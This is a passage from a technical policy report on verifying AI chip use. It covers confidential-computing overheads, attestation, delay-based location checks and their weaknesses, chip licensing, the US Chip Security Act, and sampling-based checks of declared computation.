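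Encrypting the NVLink connections between GPUs also reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11 to 18 percent. For operations that combine results from several GPUs, Asad and Grunseid report a 10 percent loss of speed, but their figures show a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is 16 percent.

The effect on inference was small when the GPUs spent most of their time on work other than communication. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 3 percent of its performance on eight GPUs and 1.5 percent on four. It lost 14 percent when its answers were only 256 tokens long, because processing the prompt requires more communication and takes up a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. The smaller losses are consistent with Nvidia's claim of 98 percent of normal performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

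Training needs more communication between GPUs. On eight B200s, each training step of a 41-billion-parameter model took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13 percent longer. Steps took 11 percent longer for a model of about 43 billion parameters that activates only some of them for each token. Asad and Grunseid summarize the training slowdown as 10 to 13 percent, but this range leaves out a test of the first model with 8-bit numbers, in which steps took 24 percent longer.

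*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger slowdowns. With four GPUs, training steps took on average 8.68 times as long as they did without confidential computing, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. In the training method tested, each GPU holds a copy of the model and passes its updates around a ring. The exchange takes 2(N − 1) rounds for N GPUs, so four GPUs need six rounds, and each round requires encryption, decryption and checks for alterations. Sending fewer, larger messages helped, but GPT-2-XL steps still took 3.03 times as long as without confidential computing.

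The disagreement most likely arises because Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic. If so, the findings of Lee and colleagues are a reason for concern about accelerators that lack such circuits, but they do not predict the overhead on a B200.

| Test | Hardware | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 | 8B to 70B models, one request at a time | 0 to 7% lower speed |
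| Zhu and colleagues | One H200 | Same models | 2 to 9% lower speed |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7B and 30B models, steady requests | 15 to 17.5% lower throughput |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Switching between three 7B to 8B models | 31 to 41% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 8B model, standard software | 34 to 39% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | 229B model, tuned software | 1.5 to 3% lower throughput |
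| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training 41B and 43B models | 11 to 24% longer steps |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs | Data-parallel training | 8.68 times as long on average |

Based on Petrie and Aarne's guesses about what developers would tolerate, the 1.5 percent overhead of well-tuned inference on four B200s would normally be acceptable, while the 3 percent overhead on eight would need the backing of regulation. The overhead for training, the subject of most proposed flexHEG rules, would need strong political support even on the hardware that handles training best.

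Petrie and Aarne's earlier estimate of 0.5 percent for encrypting PCIe traffic counted only the H100's arithmetic capacity, which was not the constraint in the B200 measurements. On the B200 server, the host's processor does this encryption on a single core per GPU. Transfers to the GPU reached 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 in normal mode.

All these tests used a single server or a single GPU. Large training runs need thousands of servers, and on the B200 system confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data sent between servers has to pass through the CPUs of both. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting delay, which could be much larger than the delay from NVLink encryption.

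The same restriction affects the proposal to put the guarantee processor in the network card. The obstacle that Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 remained on the B200 server in 2026. TDISP, a new standard, would let a virtual machine admit a network card into its protected area, but the necessary hardware and drivers were not yet available for that server. The inspecting party would also need assurance that the developer's virtual machine had admitted the card.

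### From one GPU to a rack

Nvidia first supported confidential computing on a single H100, and in *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing* (2023) it promised support for several GPUs in later releases.

Nvidia extended confidential computing to groups of Hopper GPUs by leaving the connections between them unencrypted. It made the eight-GPU version, called Protected PCIe, generally available with its CUDA 12.8 software. According to Nvidia's release notes, Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled eight-GPU servers and assigns all eight GPUs and their four NVLink switches to one virtual machine. This prevents other customers from sharing the switches, but anyone who tapped an NVLink connection could read the data.

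Blackwell adds encryption to NVLink connections, though software support arrived after the hardware. In the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one user could not get NVLink to appear in an eight-GPU confidential virtual machine. According to another reply, a later release would add the feature, and a user later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. Asad and Grunseid's tests, which used a newer driver, are better evidence that Blackwell's version works.

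Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia announced in January 2026, is designed to protect a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors as one system, and encrypts all the connections between them. VentureBeat describes it as the first rack-scale platform to extend confidential computing across processors, GPUs and NVLink. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia calls this the third generation of its technology and claims performance comparable to unencrypted operation.

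Vera Rubin hardware began shipping in August 2026, HotHardware reported that month in *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. Customers may not yet be able to use its full confidential mode. B200 owners had their hardware before the software for encrypted NVLink was ready.

| System | What confidential mode covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, one GPU | The GPU and its connection to the host | In commercial use and tested by several groups |
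| H100 or H200, eight GPUs | All eight GPUs, with unencrypted NVLink | Generally available |
| B200, eight GPUs | All eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink | Working, with published measurements |
| B300 servers and GB300 racks | Confidential virtual machines | Advertised by a seller |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them | Hardware shipping; rack-wide protection rests on Nvidia's claims |

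Supermicro, the seller in the fourth row, promotes both products in *Secure AI*. If VentureBeat is right that Vera Rubin is the first system with protection across the whole rack, the GB300 version must be more limited.

Rack-scale encryption would help with one of the hardest problems for a flexHEG, the NVLink traffic that bypasses the network card. Encryption alone would protect the developer's secrets but give the inspector no new information. A guarantee processor outside the encrypted system could not read the traffic, so it would need keys or trustworthy reports from inside.

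### Signed records of training and inference

To use confidential computing for verification, a developer could run an agreed training program inside a protected virtual machine. The program would hash the training data, train the model, hash the finished model and sign both hashes with a key created inside the virtual machine. The attestation report would link that key to the agreed program. An outsider could check the signatures and confirm that a model presented later matched the recorded hash.

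Mithril Security, a French security company, built a simpler version called AICert. It links a model's weights to the code and data used to train them. It supports this record with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component in many computers that can sign a list of the software loaded at startup. The TPM does not encrypt the GPU's memory or independently check the GPU's calculations, so AICert's certificate depends on the recorded software working correctly.

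EQTY Lab announced Verifiable Compute with Intel and Nvidia in December 2024. It creates signed records of AI training and inference using the trusted execution environments (TEEs) on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. These records come closer to the receipts proposed for flexHEG, because the hardware that performs the work also provides attestation.

An outsider can check both systems' signatures and compare the hashes with any files the developer provides. The hashes do not reveal whether the training data was lawful or dangerous, or prove that the developer recorded every training run. The public descriptions come from the companies and do not establish that the records would withstand a determined attempt at forgery. Both systems are therefore, at most, bench demonstrations of flexHEG components.

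### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard that uses attestation to control access to a model. It lets a developer send encrypted weights to a customer's data center and release the decryption key only to an approved system (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

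When the customer wants to run the model, the protected software requests a single-use random challenge from a "key broker". The processor and, if required, the GPU produce attestation evidence that covers this challenge, the software's measurement and a new encryption key. The broker checks the signatures, looks for revoked certificates and confirms that the evidence is recent. If everything matches, it encrypts the model's key so that only the approved software can decrypt it; otherwise, it withholds the key.

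This resembles the expiring licence in a flexHEG. The developer can later withdraw permission, which would prevent the customer from getting a key for the next launch. Stopping a copy already running would require its software to check for permission again and shut itself down.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also claims that two independent builds of its software produced identical copies of 5,948 files. Matching builds help outsiders confirm that a program came from the published source code, but they do not test the hardware.

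The public demonstration is much more limited. It runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 tests in the accompanying suite use artificial certificates and skip cryptographic GPU verification. Outsiders can therefore use the suite to check that the protocol handles these test cases correctly, but not to confirm OPAQUE's H100 run.

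If the H100 run worked as OPAQUE describes, it was a bench demonstration of one flexHEG function, releasing a key only after checking the software and hardware. An independent team could strengthen the evidence by repeating the exchange on its own H100 and trying to obtain the key with altered software, old attestation reports or a revoked GPU.

The standard protects a developer's model from the customer who hosts it, which only requires the developer to control the key. A treaty would also have to cover models that the hardware owner trained itself and has no reason to encrypt.

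### What the owner can still run

An attested record can prove that a particular program ran inside a TEE, but the owner can still run other programs outside it. On an H100, the owner can turn off confidential mode, reset the GPU and use it normally. A developer could train a small model in confidential mode, hand over a valid certificate and train a much larger one on the same GPUs the following month.

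Withholding a key works only when the owner needs something encrypted with that key, so it has no effect on a model whose weights the owner already has. To enforce a limit on all training, the GPU would have to block any unapproved workload, which would require changing its firmware or hardware.

Verification without enforcement may still be useful if, as in the receipt scheme described earlier, records account for all of a chip's time. Suppose inspectors know that a data center has 10,000 GPUs and require 30 days of records for each, or 7.2 million GPU-hours in total. If the attested records cover only 6 million, the developer has to explain the other 1.2 million. Confidential computing could help make the submitted records trustworthy, but it could not confirm a claim that some GPUs were idle or broken.

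Confidential mode can also make outside monitoring harder. In the test with an 8-billion-parameter model and standard software, a B200 drew 543 watts in confidential mode and 687 in normal mode, because it spent more time waiting. A power monitor calibrated on normal operation may misread the same work in confidential mode, so its designers would have to test it in both modes.

### Physical access and certification

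Nvidia claimed in its 2023 announcement that the protected environment blocks access by "anyone with physical access to the servers". But the H100 does not encrypt the GPU's main memory, because Nvidia considers memory inside the chip package safe from common physical attack tools. Lee and colleagues likewise assume that attackers can tap the connections between chips but cannot get inside the packages.

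Researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can defeat attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such physical attacks. OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem either. Pogorelec notes that no one can tell from a valid signature whether it came from an authorized machine or from an attacker who had extracted the machine's key.

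This limit is reasonable for a cloud service, where the customer can choose a provider that guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose. But in a flexHEG agreement, the owner of the building may be the attacker. Nvidia can revoke a compromised GPU's certificate, but only after somebody discovers the compromise, and a covert adversary would try to keep using the GPU's key to produce false records. The proposed remedy is a secure enclosure, which is much less developed than confidential computing.

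The H100 has a government security validation, which Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* lists as FIPS 140-3 Level 2, under certificate 5446. Corsec helped Nvidia obtain the validation, so it is not an independent source, but the US standards institute NIST and its Canadian partner run the validation program. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence, such as damage to seals or coatings. It does not require the device to respond actively to intrusion, as devices certified at Level 4 do.

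Nvidia is also seeking validation for a newer component, its Vera cryptographic module. The sec-certs *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that the module entered review on 16 September 2026. Validation would support Nvidia's claims about how the module handles keys and encryption, but the module could still be in a server that its owner is free to open.

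## Location checks, operating licences and signed updates on existing chips

A full flexHEG would have to check what a chip computes. Three narrower functions are much less demanding: confirming roughly where a chip is, stopping it when its licence expires, and accepting new firmware only with the right signatures. Chips that customers already own hold private keys and run only signed firmware, so these chips could in principle support all three. Nvidia now offers free location software, but operating licences and jointly approved updates are much less advanced.

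### Distance from delay

To check a chip's location, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the landmark times the exchange. Because the number is random, the owner can't prepare an answer in advance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the landmark is at most

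d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km.

A round trip of 5 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 500 km. If somebody moved a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its answers to a landmark in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds, so it would fail a 5-millisecond test.

The owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer than it is, because no signal travels faster than light. A slow reply to a landmark in China therefore doesn't prove that the chip is outside China, since it could be in the next building. The rule has to require proof that the chip is somewhere permitted, and someone has to follow up on missing or slow replies.

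Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that smugglers could also use dark fibre (unused cable that a customer can lease) and other fast connections to shorten response times. This would defeat a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, one of the options that O'Gara and colleagues describe. For example, if a chip 1,000 km away normally takes 20 milliseconds to answer because its traffic follows an indirect route, someone could move it 2,000 km away and lease a direct line, and it would still answer in 20 milliseconds. The system would still estimate 1,000 km, which would be wrong, but the formula's limit of 2,000 km would still be correct.

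The formula assumes that signals travel through fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so if an adversary has a chain of radio links, a 5-millisecond round trip guarantees only that the chip is within 750 km.

Ordinary delays make the check less precise. Each millisecond that the chip spends computing its signature adds 100 km to the limit. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which proposed a similar check for websites, cites about 5 milliseconds of extra delay at the edges of the network. The same delay at a data center would add 500 km to the limit. That would hardly matter in Singapore, but Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need an answer within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries.

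The location check locates the key that signs the answer, and that key may be somewhere other than the chip. If an attacker copies the key out of a chip, an ordinary computer beside the landmark can answer while the chip runs in another country. An attacker who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. Honest landmarks farther away may not reveal the false location, because they use the chip's response time to calculate only the maximum distance to it. The operator can delay the chip's answers until the false location falls within that distance.

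### Trials of location checking

Longview Philanthropy mentioned an initial prototype in its 2025 call and listed what was still missing. The prototype relied on the server's main processor to sign the answers, so a compromised processor might sign answers for a GPU in another location. Longview wanted the GPU either to sign directly or to connect to the landmark over an encrypted link that the host could not alter. It also wanted delays below about 5 milliseconds and tests against stolen keys and deliberate delays. Its accuracy target of 100 to 500 km corresponds to round trips of 1 to 5 milliseconds.

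Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary location-checking prototype worked on Nvidia's H100. This may be the prototype mentioned earlier. Location checking has therefore been demonstrated only in bench tests, and its security is largely untested.

A later trial checked whether rented cloud GPUs were where the provider claimed. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes how to draw a circle around each landmark, with a radius set by the shortest measured round trip, because congestion can only add delay. The machine must lie where all the circles overlap. If a provider claims that a machine is in Frankfurt but a landmark in Virginia gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the machine must be within 1,000 km of Virginia. Frankfurt is about 6,500 km from Virginia, so the claim is off by at least 5,500 km.

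This trial used ordinary network pings, which measure the distance to the rented machine. A separate test identified the GPU by its physical characteristics. The method needs no special access from the cloud provider, but the link between the GPU and the location is weaker than if the GPU signed the answer itself.

Reuters reported in May 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips for security. Google has no reason to deceive its own tracking system, so this is little evidence about how well such a system would work against a smuggler.

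### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced monitoring software for data-center GPUs, which it later named Fleet Intelligence. A program that customers install on their servers sends data on power use, temperature, faults and configuration to an Nvidia cloud service. The program cannot change how the GPUs operate.

The time signals take to reach Nvidia's servers can show which country a chip is in, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. This is precise enough for most export rules, but Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes.

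Use of the software was voluntary at first, but Nvidia has begun to require it from some customers.

| Date | Change | Who has to use it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nvidia announces the software | Nobody |
| May 2026 | General release, free of charge | Nobody |
| Early November 2026 | Reported condition for new Nvidia Cloud Partners in Southeast Asia | Companies seeking that status |
| 30 November 2026 | Nvidia announces a wider requirement | "Neoclouds" (specialized AI cloud companies) outside the US; no start date given |

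Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes the third step, citing Bloomberg, and adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. In its 30 November announcement, Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is a large deployment for a new tool but a small share of the chips in use, since Nvidia's cloud service alone runs hundreds of thousands.

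The software works on the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. According to Nvidia, it supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, where it checks daily or on demand that each GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. Auditors of Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200 therefore have to rely more on software that the customer controls, even though the H100 itself can produce attestation reports.

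Fleet Intelligence is deployed as a management tool. It does not yet count as a deployed defence against smuggling, because a smuggler can leave the software uninstalled or switch the chip off. A missing report is suspicious only if somebody knows which chips should be reporting, so Avellar and Grunewald also propose a central registry of chips and their owners.

### Chips that do not answer

A chip in a shipping crate cannot respond to a landmark server, so delay checks cannot detect diversion before the chip is installed. They also put little direct pressure on an owner who claims that a chip is broken or in storage, so someone has to inspect it.

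Inspections also have weaknesses. In a 2026 case, US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro sent servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A cryptographic challenge would have exposed the replicas, because they had no key to sign a response. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest checking serial numbers first, then powering on the chips and verifying their identity cryptographically.

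Inspectors could also ask an owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. If a fraction f of the owner's chips is missing and inspectors request n chips, the chance of choosing at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 5 percent missing, requesting 60 chips would give a 95 percent chance. This works without new electronics, although the embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a counterfeit.

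### A licence to keep running

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing but cannot stop it from working. With offline licensing, in which the chip itself enforces an expiring licence, a regulator could stop a chip that had failed its location check by refusing to renew its licence.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimates that a firmware update could add this to existing AI chips within a year if they have three fairly common security features:

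- **Firmware verification**, so that the owner cannot install a version without the licence check.
- **Rollback protection**, so that the owner cannot return to an older version from before licensing, which would still carry a valid signature.
- **Secure non-volatile memory**, which keeps its contents without power, so that the owner cannot restore a used-up allowance by restarting the chip.

The chip must also protect the public key it uses to check licences, because an owner who could replace that key could issue their own licences without any regulator.

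A licence could allow a fixed number of clock cycles instead of a period of time, which would avoid the need for a clock that the owner cannot adjust. For a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, 90 days of use is about 1.2 × 10^16 cycles. Running the chip more slowly would make the licence last longer but would not provide more computation.

The firmware can stop owners from evading a usage limit by deducting each hour from the chip's remaining allowance before that hour begins. If it deducted the hour at the end, the owner could cut the power after 59 minutes each time and never use up the allowance. However, deducting in advance means that an honest operator loses part of an hour whenever a server crashes.

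Nvidia has already limited how well some gaming GPUs mine cryptocurrency, which shows that a manufacturer can restrict its own products. Longview cites this as a precedent for rules enforced by a chip's own security features. Offline licensing is harder because the chip has to keep a record of its allowance through restarts, and the buyer may be a state with much more to gain from defeating the restriction than a cryptocurrency miner has.

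Longview's 2025 call still treated it as an open question whether offline licensing could run on leading Nvidia GPUs. Without a published demonstration on such a GPU, offline licensing remains a design on paper. Products already include the features that Petrie relies on, but a working prototype would share their flaws, including vulnerability to the voltage attacks on signature checks described earlier.

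### Updates that several governments approve

Chipmakers already control firmware updates through signature checks and rollback protection. For rollback protection, the chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept. When an update fixes a security flaw, the manufacturer can raise that minimum from, say, 6 to 7, and the chip will refuse version 6. Attestation can show an outsider whether an operator has installed the update.

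These systems give one company the final decision. The flexHEG proposal to require signatures from several parties is still a paper design, and it would be hard to enforce on existing chips. Even if Nvidia signed an update that required, for example, approval from three of five governments for all later versions, a chip that starts by trusting Nvidia's key would still accept a newer version, signed by Nvidia alone, that removed this requirement. Rollback protection would not prevent this, because the newer version would have a higher version number.

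Cryptographers can divide a private key into shares so that several parties must cooperate to produce one ordinary signature. Chips that check a single signature could use this method without new circuits. On existing chips, however, the stored public key matches a private key that Nvidia already controls. Dividing that key now would not prove that Nvidia had destroyed every complete copy.

A firmware retrofit would still let Nvidia, or any government that can compel Nvidia, change the rules alone. That may be acceptable for US export controls, but it would defeat the purpose of joint approval in a treaty between the US and China. Joint control therefore probably requires new chips whose startup code trusts a key that no single party has ever held, or a separate guarantee processor with its own key.

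Engineers could run a fairly small but useful demonstration of the three-of-five scheme on an open-source security chip such as OpenTitan, long before a chipmaker agreed to put it in a GPU. Outsiders could try to install an old version, an update with only two signatures, or an update with the same signature repeated three times. This would test the update process but not the chip's resistance to physical attack.

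### The US Chip Security Act

The main political pressure for location checks comes from efforts to stop chip smuggling to China. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*.

House and Senate leaders and the heads of the relevant committees have since agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Senator Tim Scott gave the last necessary approval on 3 December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century.

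The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help establish whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip. Software, firmware, hardware and periodic on-site audits can all qualify, and the department decides which options to accept. The committee did not require remote shutdown, and the department can waive some provisions if they would harm US competitiveness.

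If the department accepts audits alone, the Act will therefore give chipmakers little reason to build stronger location checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also points out that periodic audits can be announced in advance, which gives an owner time to move or replace equipment. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged use of replica servers makes the concern credible.

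The bill's supporters can cite cost as a reason to choose electronic checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing firmware for delay checks would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, found signal-based checks to be the cheapest of the options in the bill.

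Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans to go further in 2027 with a proposal that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. This would be the clearest legislative demand so far for something like Petrie's design.

### What Nvidia and China object to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, though never in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

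The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes exist on the H100. It adds that trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide before any requirement takes effect, but companies have little reason to deploy it worldwide without a requirement. Nvidia's own deployment on more than 100,000 GPUs has since weakened the claim that tracking is infeasible. The association is still right that the public has seen no serious test of whether smugglers could fool the tracking.

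In a separate dispute over remote disablement, the Cyberspace Administration of China questioned Nvidia in 2025 about the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, denied that the chips contained back doors, kill switches or spyware, and Nvidia urged policymakers not to require them. Nvidia repeated the denial when it announced its monitoring software in December 2025, and stressed that customers choose whether to install the software.

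Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that the bill doesn't require a hidden function or a way to turn chips off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that on-site audits would accommodate data centers without an internet connection. Location checks can also reveal fairly little, since a 500 km limit can identify a country without identifying a building. Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, collects detailed information about a customer's equipment that a foreign government might not want to share.

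This reply does not cover operating licences, which are meant to stop a chip that lacks permission. Publishing the design would address the complaint about hidden access, but anyone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips, and anyone who destroyed it could eventually stop legitimate ones. If only the US government or an American company held the key, China would have good reason to see the licence as the remote shutdown it asked Nvidia about.

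## Experiments on checking what a chip has computed

A guarantee processor records only matrix multiplications, memory transfers and network packets, even if its keys are genuine, its enclosure is sound and it has a full view of its accelerator. The rules, however, are about training runs, model sizes or safety tests. The same multiplication could help answer a customer's question or train a model beyond an agreed limit, so the processor needs a reliable way to determine from low-level records whether a rule has been followed.

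*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed two unsolved problems in classifying workloads: how to do it without exposing private data, and how to keep it reliable when customers disguise their work. Researchers have since made progress on both, and on confirming which model produced an answer.

### Four ways to check a workload

Petrie and Aarne compare four approaches.

| Approach | Privacy | Robustness | Burden on developers |
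|---|---|---|---|
| Logs for auditors | Poor; auditors may see the model and data | Good, if auditors have enough time and skill | Explaining past work |
| Automatic scanning | Good | Weakest; disguises can succeed and honest work can trigger alarms | Very low |
| Declared compute graph | Good | Potentially strong, if the device can check the declarations | Software that declares each operation |
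| Restricted programming framework | Good | Strong, if nobody can get around the framework | Rewriting work to fit the framework |

The device creates logs for auditors by copying the accelerator's memory at random moments and keeping a hash of each copy in protected storage. The developer later hands over the full copies, along with the code and data that explain how the memory changed between them. Skilled engineers may need a long time to rule out a well-hidden violation. The developer could protect recent secrets by releasing the logs after a delay, or only after an incident.

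Automatic scanning uses a classifier to infer the type of workload from signs such as clock cycles, memory use and communication patterns. If it wrongly flags a workload, the developer may have to reveal that workload to show that it is allowed, or write a harmless program that triggers the same false alarm. An overt adversary can keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes, but evasion is harder for a covert adversary because inspectors can run improved classifiers on old logs. Keeping the classifier secret helps, but rival states may insist on seeing how it works.

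With a compute graph, the developer declares every operation and the data it uses. A static declaration describes the whole workload in advance, so the device can reject the workload before it starts. Static declarations do not suit mixture-of-experts models, which use the data to choose the few parts of the network that process each token. With a dynamic declaration, the developer reports each operation as it happens. This works for mixture-of-experts models, and it also avoids having to predict what a program will do, which no general method can do for every program.

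A restricted framework gives developers a limited set of functions for using the chip. It could require them to enter the model's size, for example, or leave out functions that a forbidden workload needs. Adapting a popular tool such as PyTorch would save effort, but its programmers did not write it to withstand attack.

Petrie and Aarne recommend dynamic compute graphs for ambitious research and the other approaches for faster deployment. They estimate that an accelerator runs about 10 kernels (small GPU programs) per second and that describing each one takes 1 kilobyte. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then add 1 gigabyte per second to the log, too much for every device to keep a full copy.

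That estimate looks far too low for some workloads. In the B200 test by Asad and Grunseid, the host made about 185 submissions during each 4.51-millisecond step of text generation, or roughly 41,000 per second. If each submission added 1 kilobyte to the log, 100,000 accelerators would produce about 4 terabytes per second. Each step repeats nearly the same operations, so a compressed log could be much smaller, but the design would have to include compression from the start.

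### Counting operations and checking a sample

A compute graph could replace the local operation count that the earlier counting scheme takes for granted with declarations that the guarantee processor checks.

Suppose accelerator A multiplies two matrices, each with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn operations, so this multiplication takes about 2 × 8,192³, or 1.1 trillion. A's declaration identifies the operation, the blocks of memory it reads and the block it writes. A then sends the result to accelerator B, which uses it in two more multiplications of the same size.

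The software follows the graph backwards from B's final output through every block of data that contributed to it and counts each operation once, for a total of 3.3 trillion. If A also did unrelated work before sending its result, this count would exclude that work, but the simpler scheme would include it.

The guarantee processor can check A's declaration without repeating all 1.1 trillion operations. It picks a random entry in the output, reads the matching row and column of the inputs, and recomputes that entry with 16,384 operations. The output has 67 million entries, so this takes one 67-millionth of the original work.

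As with random inspections of chips, if a fraction f of the declared operations is false and the processor checks n of them independently, the chance of finding at least one false declaration is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

For f = 1 percent and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The size of the workload hardly matters. Finding a fraction ten times smaller with the same confidence takes about ten times as many checks. The formula depends on several assumptions:

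- The accelerator cannot predict which operations the processor will check.
- Each check of a false operation exposes it. If only a tenth of the entries in each false result are wrong and the processor recomputes one entry, the chance of detection after 300 checks falls from 95 to 26 percent.
- The processor reads the real inputs and outputs. An attacker who controls the memory readings could supply numbers that fit together.
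- The developer declares every operation, since an undeclared one can never be in the sample.
- Cheating requires many false declarations. If one false entry in a million is enough, 300 checks will find it only 0.03 percent of the time.

Honest results must also pass almost every time. If each check has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, an honest developer has a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. False alarms are a concern because two properly working GPUs can give different answers to the same calculation.

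The differences come from rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the order in which they add the parts depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a 235-billion-parameter model received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, although it was set to always choose the most likely token.

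### Repeating a training run

Small rounding differences can build up during training, because each step starts from the results of the last. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a way to repeat training exactly on different GPUs. The trainer calculates at higher precision than the final result needs and rounds after intermediate steps, so small differences usually disappear. When a value is so close to a rounding boundary that another GPU might round it the other way, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way.

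"Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism" reports exact replication of training across three types of Nvidia GPU (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. The method needed much less time and storage than cryptographic proofs of training. But both models were far smaller than the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, about 3,500 times as many as the language model tested, and was trained across thousands of accelerators.

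*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating part of a developer's declared work in a data center that both sides trust. The data center would reveal only whether the work matched the declaration. Finding a data center both sides trust could be harder than solving the rounding problem, since the paper compares the sensitivity of the information to that of the locations of nuclear weapons.

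Large-scale training also uses some operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order, even on the same GPU. Cankaya (2026) notes in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that predictable alternatives exist and that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable. However, Cankaya tested only inference.

### Confirming which model produced an answer

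An inspector may want to know whether a data center used the model it declared. Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, a method for checking this that tolerates rounding differences.

A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the software then adds random noise and chooses the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise and should nearly always choose the same token. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. When the choices differ, the verifier calculates

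d = (ℓ_v + T × g_v) − (ℓ_c + T × g_c),

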